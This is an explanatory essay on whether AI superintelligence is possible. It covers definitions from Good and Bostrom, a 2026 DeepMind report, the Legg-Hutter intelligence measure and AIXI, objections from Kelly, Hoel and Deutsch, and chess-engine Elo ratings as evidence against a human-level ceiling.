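# Whether superintelligence is possible, and what the answer means for AI progress

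## What superintelligence means and how it could be impossible

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability across virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. Existing systems beat every human at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy. Researchers disagree about whether AI will go far beyond human ability or plateau near the level of the best people. They disagree partly about facts and partly because people use the sentence "superintelligence is impossible" to make at least four different claims.

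### Definitions from Good and Bostrom

The idea of superintelligence goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine must far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, so a program that only plays chess doesn't qualify, however well it plays. Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and he expected it to design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion".

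The word "superintelligence" owes its present meaning to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creative work in science. Such an intellect could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a lump of cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but they do not qualify because Bostrom does not regard them as intellects and they do worse than a single brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

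Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines the term slightly more loosely, as an intellect that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), two philosophers who want to abandon the concept, treat this definition as the formal version of Good's idea. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets a stricter bar, requiring the system to outdo large groups of experts.

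The 2014 book also divides superintelligence into three forms, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a reading group on the book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. Its builders can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is beyond humans in practice, much as human thought is beyond other animals. The guide compares the three forms to the ways a baker can get better, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

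These forms suit different tasks. Someone who thought ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually produce the others, so in the long run all of them could do the same things. The division still matters because an objection can apply to one form but not another. For example, a person who doubts that any mind could be much deeper than Einstein's may accept that a mind as deep as his could run a thousand times faster.

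### AGI, continual learning and timelines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks about as well as a human. Genewein and colleagues set the level at the median person. They add that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, since current models are. Some writers use the term for something much more capable. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) defines an AGI as able to learn anything that any agent can learn. Humans don't meet that definition, since no one can recover a password from the sound of typing, as software can. The definition also makes AGI the same thing as superintelligence, so there is a good reason to keep the human-level meaning, which lets us ask what lies between the two.

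Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after a system has gone into use. A new employee is better at the job after six months because they have learned from the work. Most AI models do not improve this way. The chapter *Future of AI* in the textbook *Deep Learning with Python* explains that this is because training fixes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and they stay frozen while the model answers new requests. Notes from an earlier session can help the model in the next one, but they don't change its parameters.

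An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will exist, usually given as a probability distribution over years. Bostrom's 1998 paper contains an early forecast of a similar kind, which shows how much such forecasts depend on their inputs. He multiplied about 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and got roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second as an upper estimate for the brain. A calculation by the roboticist Hans Moravec, based on the retina, gave 10¹⁴. If computer speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would match the brain between 2004 and 2008 on the low estimate and between 2015 and 2024 on the high one. Allowing for software as well, Bostrom argued for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. An AGI timeline forecasts only when AI will reach human level, not how far it could advance beyond that.

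### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who calls superintelligence impossible may mean any of these:

1. No meaning: the idea does not describe anything coherent.
2. A ceiling: ability cannot rise much above that of the best humans.
3. No route: higher levels exist, but today's AI cannot lead to them.
4. Little power: AI can reach higher levels, but they add little power over the world.

One objection to the term "superintelligence" is that intelligence consists of many abilities, which are hard to combine into a single score. Decathlon officials had to agree on a table that converts ten results into points, and a different table can produce a different winner. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same argument about minds. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments and no neutral way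 to weight them, so for any formula that puts a machine at one level, another that is about as plausible will put it at a different level. They would drop the whole scale from narrow AI (systems for one kind of task) through AGI to superintelligence.

But an athlete who wins all ten events wins under any sensible scoring table. Good's and Bostrom's definitions likewise need no overall score, because they require superiority field by field. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a machine is unlikely to be superior in every field, because one built so differently from a brain will probably keep some weak spots. That is a prediction about machines rather than an objection to what "superintelligence" means. The word "virtually" still leaves a problem of meaning, since somebody has to decide which fields count and how finely to divide them.

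Researchers can reject the term "AGI" and still have high expectations for AI. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) call AGI a flawed concept and question whether human intelligence is truly general. They instead propose aiming for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do.

Tic-tac-toe is an everyday example of a ceiling. A child can learn to force a draw every time, and no opponent, however intelligent, can change that. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, puts "optimal" play, which cannot be improved, in a different class from "strongly superhuman" play. A task's headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, and the ceiling claim is that most intellectual work has almost none. The AI researcher François Chollet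 has said something close to this, in a post that Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet calls intelligence a conversion ratio (roughly, of experience into skill) with a best possible value, so raising it is more like "making the ball rounder" than making a tower taller. Past some point, further improvement is barely noticeable.

Both sides agree that there is some limit to what intelligent machines can do. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, writes that no machine, however intelligent, will break the laws of physics or compute a function that is beyond every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Genewein and colleagues, who think a plateau near human level is unlikely, also write that superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". The two sides disagree about how high the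 limit is. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski is a critic of the idea of superintelligence, but his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), on the site Idle Words, fairly presents the case for a limit well above human level. Someone who had met a cheetah in pre-industrial times might have thought that nothing could go faster, but people later built motorcycles. Human brains may likewise be only the best that evolution could reach.

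Superintelligence could also be possible in principle but out of reach because nobody knows how to build it. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport says he will start worrying about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once someone is close to cloning dinosaurs. Dinosaurs are clearly possible, since they once lived, but nobody knows how to get from present-day genetics to a live one. In its mild form, the claim about AI is that the current method, training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, will stop producing progress, and that superintelligence will stay out of reach until somebody finds a new method. Genewein and colleagues allow that the current method could reach that point by the end of the decade.

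The strong form rules out every method. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that even AGI is mathematically impossible, because human beings and their surroundings are complex systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. Their argument rests on ergodicity, the property that a process's average over one long history equals its average over all possible histories. Their example of a process without this property is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances, in every round. Across many players, the average growth factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. But over a long run, one player has about as many bad rounds as good ones, so the growth factor per round is √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5%, and almost everyone who keeps playing goes broke.

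Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning has a related weakness. Training finds a model with a small average error on past examples, but this guarantees good results later only if the later cases come from the same distribution. They hold that human life never keeps to one distribution. The usual reply is that a brain is a physical system and that a computer can in principle simulate any physical system. They answer that nobody could ever obtain the equations and the starting state for about 10²⁶ interacting particles. Their conclusion also depends on the premise that a machine needs an adequate model of human beings to match what human beings do.

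The claim about power could be true even if machines out-think everyone. In Cegłowski's example, Einstein tries to get a cat into a carrier. If the cat does not want to go in, physics doesn't help, and Einstein has to grab the cat, which "could do pretty well for itself" in the struggle. The dispute is over the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more people or machines achieve in a field when the thinking applied to it improves and everything else stays the same. Returns are low wherever muscle, waiting time or other people's consent limits progress. Bostrom starts from the opposite view in his short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which describes human brain power as arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor in the development of human civilization".

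Evidence against one of these claims doesn't refute the others. A program that no grandmaster can beat proves that chess can be played better than the best humans play it, but has no bearing on the cat example. A system that settles questions no living mathematician can may succeed because computers can check proofs, in which case the same method could still stall in fields where nobody can check answers quickly. Only a working superintelligence would settle the doubts about meaning, ceiling and route all at once, and even then its power over the world would be an open question.

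In practice, critics mix these claims. Cegłowski's talk contains a version of all four. It argues that intelligence may not be a quantity anyone can maximise, that human-level intelligence may be a trade-off that cripples anything smarter, that neural networks offer nothing to adjust short of retraining on more data, and, through the example of the cat, that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee control over others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, sorted the talk into 22 separate critiques in its reply, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). A critic who gives up one claim and falls back on another may still be right, but is then defending a different conclusion.

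### What this means for AGI

If all four claims are false, AGI is a stage on the way to much more capable AI. If any one of them is true, AGI is closer to an end point. Genewein and colleagues similarly contrast a single transformative change when AGI arrives with a series of such changes that continues afterwards.

AGI would be near the end of AI progress in a different sense under each claim. If the ceiling on intelligence is low, the work left after AGI is mostly to make it expert, cheap and plentiful. If no known method leads to superintelligence, progress stops at or before AGI until someone invents a new method. If extra intelligence brings little power, machines may become far more intelligent than AGI while the world looks much as it would have with AGI alone. If the idea of superintelligence has no meaning, progress beyond AGI consists only of separate gains in separate fields.

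AGI would be an end point in the full sense only if there were limits on speed and numbers as well as on the quality of thought, because no company has anything like a million fast copies of a competent engineer. Each of the claims could also hold in some fields and not in others. Headroom can be zero in one game and vast in another, and better thinking may produce results immediately in one science but have to wait years for experiments in another.

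## Google DeepMind's 2026 report and the dispute over measuring intelligence

In June 2026, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind released *From AGI to ASI* (artificial superintelligence), the fullest case that machine intelligence need not stop near the human level. The fourteen authors, who have since revised the paper, think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least once many AI systems work together. They give no date for when AI will surpass that level, and they list several things that could stall progress first. In a follow-up essay in November, *What comes after AGI?*, lead author Genewein (2026) described the period after AGI as a subject moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research.

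The report makes a practical argument about what computers can do that brains cannot. It also makes a theoretical argument based on a scale of intelligence that extends far past any human, and critics have mostly disputed that scale.

### How high the bar is

Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system that, on virtually any problem, reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts in about a tenth of the time. The experts, about as many as work in a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, have ten years to work on a single problem with the technology of 2010. If there are 30,000 of them, the system has to surpass the results of 300,000 years of expert work in about one year.

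The report fixes the date because better tools make people more capable, so the human standard keeps rising. Without a fixed date, people could pass any test by first building a superintelligence and then asking it for the answer. The report also considers defining a system as superintelligent once a large group of humans can no longer improve its results, but sets this definition aside, partly because it would set an even higher standard.

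Google DeepMind's 2026 report sets a very high bar for superintelligence. A machine that could out-think any individual scientist alive, but not a whole field of them, would fall short. So would a machine that matched human experts in every subject, which the report places between AGI and superintelligence. Someone can therefore doubt that AI will ever meet this bar and still expect it to surpass every individual human. Nobody can run the test directly, because, as the report acknowledges, a benchmark involving that many experts over that many years would be completely impractical.

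### What computers can do that brains cannot

The practical argument starts from the fact that an AI system is a program, which can run on any sufficiently powerful computer and move to a better one when it becomes available. A language model can take in several books in seconds. More hardware can speed up each step of its processing or let it follow many lines of thought at once. Its memory can be far larger than a person's, and today's models have already memorised large parts of the internet.

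The ability to be copied may be AI's most important advantage. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and training a second takes just as long. Once a company has trained an AI system to do a job, it can make another as quickly as it can copy a file, and the copy has everything the original had learned. Copies can also pool what they learn afterwards. All these advantages grow with the available computing power, and brains have no equivalent way to grow.

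Genewein and colleagues also mention some drawbacks. Digital computers may use more energy than analog hardware, which is more like the brain. They also cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, compact ideas about the world because they can only take in and pass on information slowly. A machine without that limit may not need such ideas, and so may never form them. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions at least to some degree, but are not sure that this is enough.

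The report estimates the yearly growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms get the same result from about a third of the computation. Together, these rates multiply effective compute by 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 a year, which the report rounds down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, so for each copy of an AI system that can run today, there could be more copies than there are people on Earth.

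Investment almost certainly can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for a decade. It would multiply about 9,500 times, and a budget that started at 100 billion dollars a year would end up several times larger than the world economy. But the report estimates that even without growing investment, the cost of running a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, work that costs 1 billion dollars today would cost about 250,000 dollars in six years and just under 1,000 dollars in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that only the richest companies can pay for now, even if the best systems never improved.

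None of this shows that more computing power produces more intelligence. If each step in ability needs ten times as much compute as the one before, then tenfold growth every year produces one step a year. The report leaves open whether progress will be that slow or much faster. It also points out that just adding compute to a brute-force search fails on nearly every realistic problem, including chess, because the number of possibilities grows too quickly. Most of the gains come from searching more cleverly.

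### Limits that apply to any machine

The report has a table of fundamental limits, which looks like this in condensed form:

| Limit | What it means |
|---|---|
| Physics | No signal travels faster than light. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. There is a maximum speed of computation, and a maximum amount of information that fits in a given space with a given energy. |
| Real time | Where no simulation is accurate enough, as with weather, living things and economies, an experiment takes as long as it takes. |
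| Physical work | Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible to make with finite resources. |
| Ignorance | Missing knowledge and imprecise measurements limit what anyone can predict or control. |
| Complexity | Some problems need more computation than any real computer can supply. |
| Logic | Some truths have no proof within a given formal system, and no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop running. |

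These limits apply to people too, so the table alone gives no reason to think that humans are close to any of them. A rough calculation suggests that humans are not close to the physical limits. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at that minimum. Bostrom's 1998 paper put the upper estimate for the brain at roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. Even if every operation erased a hundred bits, the brain would be about 700 times below the limit. Signals in the fastest nerve fibres travel at around 120 metres a second, and light is more than two million times faster. Physics does not put a ceiling at the level of the brain, but the calculation does not show how much cleverer a machine would be if it used the extra capacity.

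The limits on experiments and physical work are different because they already slow human scientists down. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would still have to wait for cells to grow in a biology experiment.

Limits from complexity theory are hard to turn into forecasts. Perfect chess, for example, would require searching a tree of possible games that is too large for any computer, so Genewein and colleagues conclude that even a superintelligence will not play provably perfect chess. But programs play extremely well without searching the whole tree. An impossibility result usually rules out an exact solution in the worst case, but a good approximation may take little computation. Often the only way to find out is to look for one. Conjectured limits can also be wrong. Genewein and colleagues cite recent AI work that includes candidate refutations of the Exponential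 Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. They admit that they can't tell from their table whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate.

### The Legg-Hutter score and AIXI

The theoretical argument requires a way to compare the general intelligence of different minds. Two of the DeepMind authors had already proposed one. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned an informal definition of intelligence, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", into a formula.

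An environment, in their sense, is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, and no environment pays out more than 1 in total. The score of an agent π is then

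$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here E is the set of all environments a computer could simulate, and μ is one of them. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long string of coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description gets about one millionth.

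Legg and Hutter favour simple environments partly because the sum has infinitely many terms, so they can't all count equally. They also want to reward preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts, a habit people already regard as intelligent. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10. Hardly anyone would bet on 58, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same first four numbers and then 58.

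The score gives sensible results for simple programs. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, scores very low because it collects reward in one fairly complex environment and fails almost everywhere else. A crude program that remembers which actions have earned reward scores higher, since many environments have some regularity it can exploit. Remembering further back raises its score again, because it can then discover, for example, that alternating between two buttons earns reward. Looking ahead also raises the score. In one environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and get a much larger one on the way down. A program that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom and misses the larger one.

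The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It starts with a hypothesis for every computable environment it could be in, giving simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the rest. It then takes the action with the greatest expected reward over the whole future, averaged over all the hypotheses by weight, and repeats the process. It needs no separate rule for when to explore, because exploring already has the highest expected reward when what it learns is likely to bring more reward later.

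AIXI is the best agent on average, but not the best in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a man lays out twenty 10-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who says yes wins the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying yes every time, but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

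No computer can run AIXI, as Genewein and colleagues state. Finding the shortest program that describes something would require knowing which programs eventually stop, and no general method can determine that. Approximations improve with more computation, but the simplest ones need enormous increases in computing power for modest gains. The universal intelligence score is uncomputable for the same reason. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls it a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

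AIXI therefore adds only limited support to the case for superintelligence. It shows that "more intelligent" can have an exact meaning across every computable task and that the scale has a top, but not how far up the scale real machines can get or where people are on it. Legg and Hutter say it is hard to know how well a human would do without experiments, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Yampolskiy thinks a system combining the abilities of existing programs would already beat any individual person on average over all possible problems. He wrote this in 2020, when no AI system could do most office jobs, so a scale that can put the AI of that year above every human is a poor guide to when machines will overtake humans in the ordinary sense.

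### Kelly's objection: there is no ladder

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his site The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea of a scale of intelligence. He argues that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. Evolution isn't a ladder with humans at the top either, since every species alive today has been evolving for the same length of time.

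The Legg-Hutter score doesn't fully resolve this. Ranking every agent on a single scale requires choosing weights, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to that step. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge that two agents can have the same score but be good at quite different things, and they expect real AI systems to have uneven abilities.

But their bar for superintelligence doesn't depend on the score, because like Bostrom's definition it requires superiority field by field. Kelly doubts that one machine could do this. He compares minds to the machines of the industrial revolution, which together can outdo a person at running, lifting and cutting, although no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. He thinks every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will be worse at each task than a specialist.

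Kelly concedes more with this comparison than he intends. Under DeepMind's definition, a superintelligence could consist of millions of cooperating copies, some of them specialists. If specialised AI systems together could do all the thinking that human experts do, and do it better, they would meet the definition even if none of them could do it alone. They would still have to coordinate, but this is easier for programs that can exchange messages than for a crane and a sewing machine.

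Kelly also asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He argues that everything physical has a limit, including temperature, space and speed, so reason should have one too. That is a fair objection to the idea of infinite intelligence, but it does not show that the limit is near human intelligence.

### Hoel's objection: no free lunch

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, tries to show that the trade-offs are unavoidable. He first made the argument in 2017 and later updated it on his site, The Intrinsic Perspective. It draws on David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorems, according to which all search and learning methods perform the same on average if every possible problem is equally likely. Any advantage a method has on some problems is therefore offset by worse performance on others.

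To see why, suppose a program sees the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and has to guess the third. There are eight possible sequences, and each two-bit opening begins two of them, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. Whatever the program guesses after a given opening, it is right about one of those two sequences and wrong about the other. Every rule, however clever, therefore gets four of the eight right, the same 50% expected from flipping a coin.

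Now give the simpler sequences more weight. Assume, for illustration, that the shortest program for a constant sequence is 2 bits long, the shortest for an alternating sequence is 3 bits, and the shortest for any other sequence is 4 bits. With each extra bit halving the weight, as in the Legg-Hutter score, the weights add up to 1:

| First two bits | Third bit continues the pattern | Weight | Third bit breaks the pattern | Weight |
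|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000 | 1/4 | 001 | 1/16 |
| 01 | 010 | 1/8 | 011 | 1/16 |
| 10 | 101 | 1/8 | 100 | 1/16 |
| 11 | 111 | 1/4 | 110 | 1/16 |

A program that always continues the pattern now scores 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/4, and one that always breaks it scores 1/4. One that repeats the last bit is right about 000, 011, 100 and 111, so it scores 5/8. Some methods are now better than others, although the list of sequences hasn't changed.

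Legg and Hutter reply that the no-free-lunch theorem assumes all problems are equally likely, and their score does not. Later papers proved that some methods do better than others when simpler problems have more weight. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proved this for classification, and *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proved it for optimisation.

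The equal weighting is also a strange assumption about the world. Nearly all long sequences are patternless, as *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) explains. Fewer than one in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. An average over all sequences is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, from which nobody could learn anything. Real physics is full of regularities, and science works because of them. One of Hoel's readers pointed out in a comment that if the theorem ruled out machines that are better than humans at most things, it would also rule out humans who are better than lizards at most things.

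Hoel knows about the assumption and says he does not want to rely on the theorem itself. He proposes a looser "No Free Lunch principle", according to which adapting a brain or a network to one problem handicaps it for others. His example is an organism fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. It would have to withstand heat better than bacteria at deep-sea vents, reproduce faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel says no one could build such a creature, though anyone can define it. He argues that, in the same way, no single network will play perfect Go, bluff at poker, factor huge numbers and plan world domination. He also cites a study in which no game-playing program did well across the whole selection of computer games.

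This is a better argument than the theorem, but it sets a much higher standard than the DeepMind report's definition of superintelligence. Under that definition, a machine only has to beat people, who can't play perfect Go or factor numbers faster than a program written for that purpose. The machine can also use the specialised program, as an accountant uses a calculator. Yampolskiy goes further and says that the no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to an AI system that can choose among many algorithms. Strictly speaking, they do, because a procedure for choosing algorithms is itself an algorithm, but such a system does avoid the practical difficulty that Hoel describes.

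Trade-offs also depend on the total resources available. In a one-volume encyclopedia, a longer article on chemistry means a shorter one on history, but a thirty-volume encyclopedia has room for longer articles on both. The human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on food, and evolution did not select it for doing mathematics. A data centre has far more space and energy, so it could be better than a brain at many things at once before its own trade-offs start to matter.

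In a later note to the essay, Hoel concedes that individual AI agents can now do very well across multiple tasks, and he expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. He still believes that true superintelligence is impossible. But since he accepts that one system can be as general as a person, he needs a reason why the trade-offs would become prohibitive just above the human level, and the principle doesn't provide one.

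### Which worlds should count

Weighting by simplicity answers the no-free-lunch theorem, but how simple something is depends partly on the language in which the programs are written. In another language, the sequences that break the pattern in the example above could have the shortest programs, and the rule that always breaks it would then rank first.

The chosen language is technically called the reference machine. A translator program lets any general-purpose language imitate any other, so switching languages changes a complexity by at most the translator's length. That hardly matters for long descriptions, but it can matter a great deal for short ones, which carry most of the weight. Legg and Hutter admit that a different reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent, and that no elegant solution exists. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent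 machines if the reference machine is simple. AIXI's first place also depends on the choice. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that AIXI has the maximum score if it and the measure use the same reference machine.

*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that the formula gives a very high weight to the simplest problems. Fully describing a hospital or a stock market would take an enormous number of bits, so running a hospital well adds almost nothing directly to an agent's score. Genewein and colleagues concede the general point that an average over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for AI that has to be useful in this one. They suggest restricting the set of worlds or choosing a different reference machine. Restricting the set requires strong assumptions about which worlds matter, and a hard restriction would lose many of the proofs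 about AIXI.

They add that they do not use the score literally, and their practical argument does not depend on it. A company that copies a capable AI system a million times gets a million workers, whatever the right formula for intelligence is.

### Deutsch's objection: humans are already universal

The physicist David Deutsch accepts that AGI is possible but denies that any mind could be above ours in kind, as ours is above a chimpanzee's. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", by analogy with universal computers. A laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory, because both are universal machines. Deutsch thinks human understanding crossed a similar threshold, so that people can create new explanations without limit and can therefore understand anything that any mind can. Machines could have more speed and memory,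 but people can extend their own with computers.

Yampolskiy collects examples that seem to show the opposite. In one, the AI researcher Yann LeCun imagines a surgeon cutting the roughly one million nerve fibres that run from each of an infant's eyes to the brain, then reconnecting them in a random order. The same information would reach the brain, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. A computer has no such trouble with a fixed reordering of its input. In another example, from Chollet, people are fairly good at finding the shortest route between cities, but when asked to find the longest, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

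Deutsch has an answer to both examples. They show that people are bad at certain tasks without tools, but his claim was about what people can explain. A person can understand what a scrambled optic nerve does and write a program that unscrambles it.

But his claim also leaves out time. Kelly, who agrees with Deutsch about little else, points out that universal computers are equivalent only if one ignores time and memory. A laptop that needs ten thousand years to run a program can't run it in practice. Similarly, an explanation that would take a person five hundred years to work out is within human reach only in principle.

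Speed, memory and copying might be enough to meet DeepMind's bar for superintelligence. In one year, 30,000 copies each working ten times as fast as a human expert would do the 300,000 years of expert work in the earlier example. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI workers could grow about 25-fold a year, which would turn 50 copies into more than 30,000 in two years. They find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would not amount to superintelligence, even if none were a genius.

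The arithmetic assumes that the copies are as good as experts, whereas AGI as the authors define it only matches the median person. It also assumes that the problem can be split into parts. When each step of reasoning depends on the last, running faster helps but adding copies doesn't. Human organisations also benefit from members who think differently, while a million copies of one model may all make the same mistake. The authors say that today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel and much less from specialising. They leave open which problems such groups can solve better than their individual members.

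Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors, has a more basic worry, which the report calls the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mainly from human writing, so they start with concepts that people have already worked out. The report considers it highly improbable that a model trained on just as much text, but with only pre-Newtonian science, would reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If AI systems can only recombine human concepts, they are not universal explainers in Deutsch's sense, and running them faster would not make them so. New concepts also need testing against the physical world, and faster computing does not make physical processes run faster.

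Even then, the authors do not expect progress to end at the human level. They think the barrier might hold each individual system there while large groups of systems exceeded what groups of people can do. Deutsch's argument does not exclude this. People might be able to understand each discovery such a group made, if someone had time to explain it, and still be unable to keep up.

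## How far chess programs have passed the best players

The ceiling claim is the easiest of the four to test, because in a few fields machines have already passed the best people and the results have been recorded. Chess has the best records. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2006 a program on an ordinary desktop computer beat a later champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in the last major match between a person and a machine. If ability could not rise much above that of the best humans, chess programs would have levelled off around then, but they have kept improving for the twenty years since.

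### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the average score per game that A can expect is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Equally rated players expect half a point each. With a 400-point lead, A expects 1/(1 + 1/10) = 10/11 of a point, or about 91%. With an 800-point lead, A expects 1/(1 + 1/100) = 100/101 of a point, or about 99%. Players gain rating points when they score better than the formula predicts and lose them when they score worse.

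Magnus Carlsen leads the human list for December 2026 with 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). That is his lowest rating since 2010, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are 12 points behind. For programs, the usual reference is CCRL (2026), a group of volunteers who play chess engines against one another. Its May list for blitz (fast chess) had Stockfish 17.1, a free engine, on top with 3792. Under the rating formula, the 988-point gap gives Stockfish an expected score of 99.7%, equivalent to Carlsen drawing about one game in 150 and losing the rest.

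That calculation is only a rough guide, because ratings are relative to the pool of players, and Carlsen earned his against people while Stockfish earned its against other programs. Even within CCRL, a program's rating can differ between lists. In Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Stockfish 18 has 4093 points on one list and 3829 on another, for two variants of chess with different starting positions.

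Nobody doubts that the best chess programs are stronger than the best players. Stockfish's developers write that version 18 is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware. In 2020 they estimated that Stockfish 11 could score evenly against the human champion with a thousandth of his thinking time. The engines are still improving. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points on the version before it, and Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 more. A 44-point lead means an expected score of about 56% against the previous version.

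### The same progress on three scales

Whether 44 points is a lot depends on the scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity. In the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from their results, each player has a strength, and the odds that one beats another are the ratio of their strengths. Every 400 Elo points multiply strength by ten. Here is what that means for an engine playing against an opponent who never changes:

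| Engine's lead in Elo points | Ratio of strengths | Engine's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Suppose the engine gains 40 points a year, so that it moves down one row every ten years. Its improvement is then linear by the measure in the first column and exponential by the measure in the second. Ord mentions papers that contrast chess with other fields because chess programs improve "only" linearly, and notes that these papers could just as well have reported exponential improvement as their headline.

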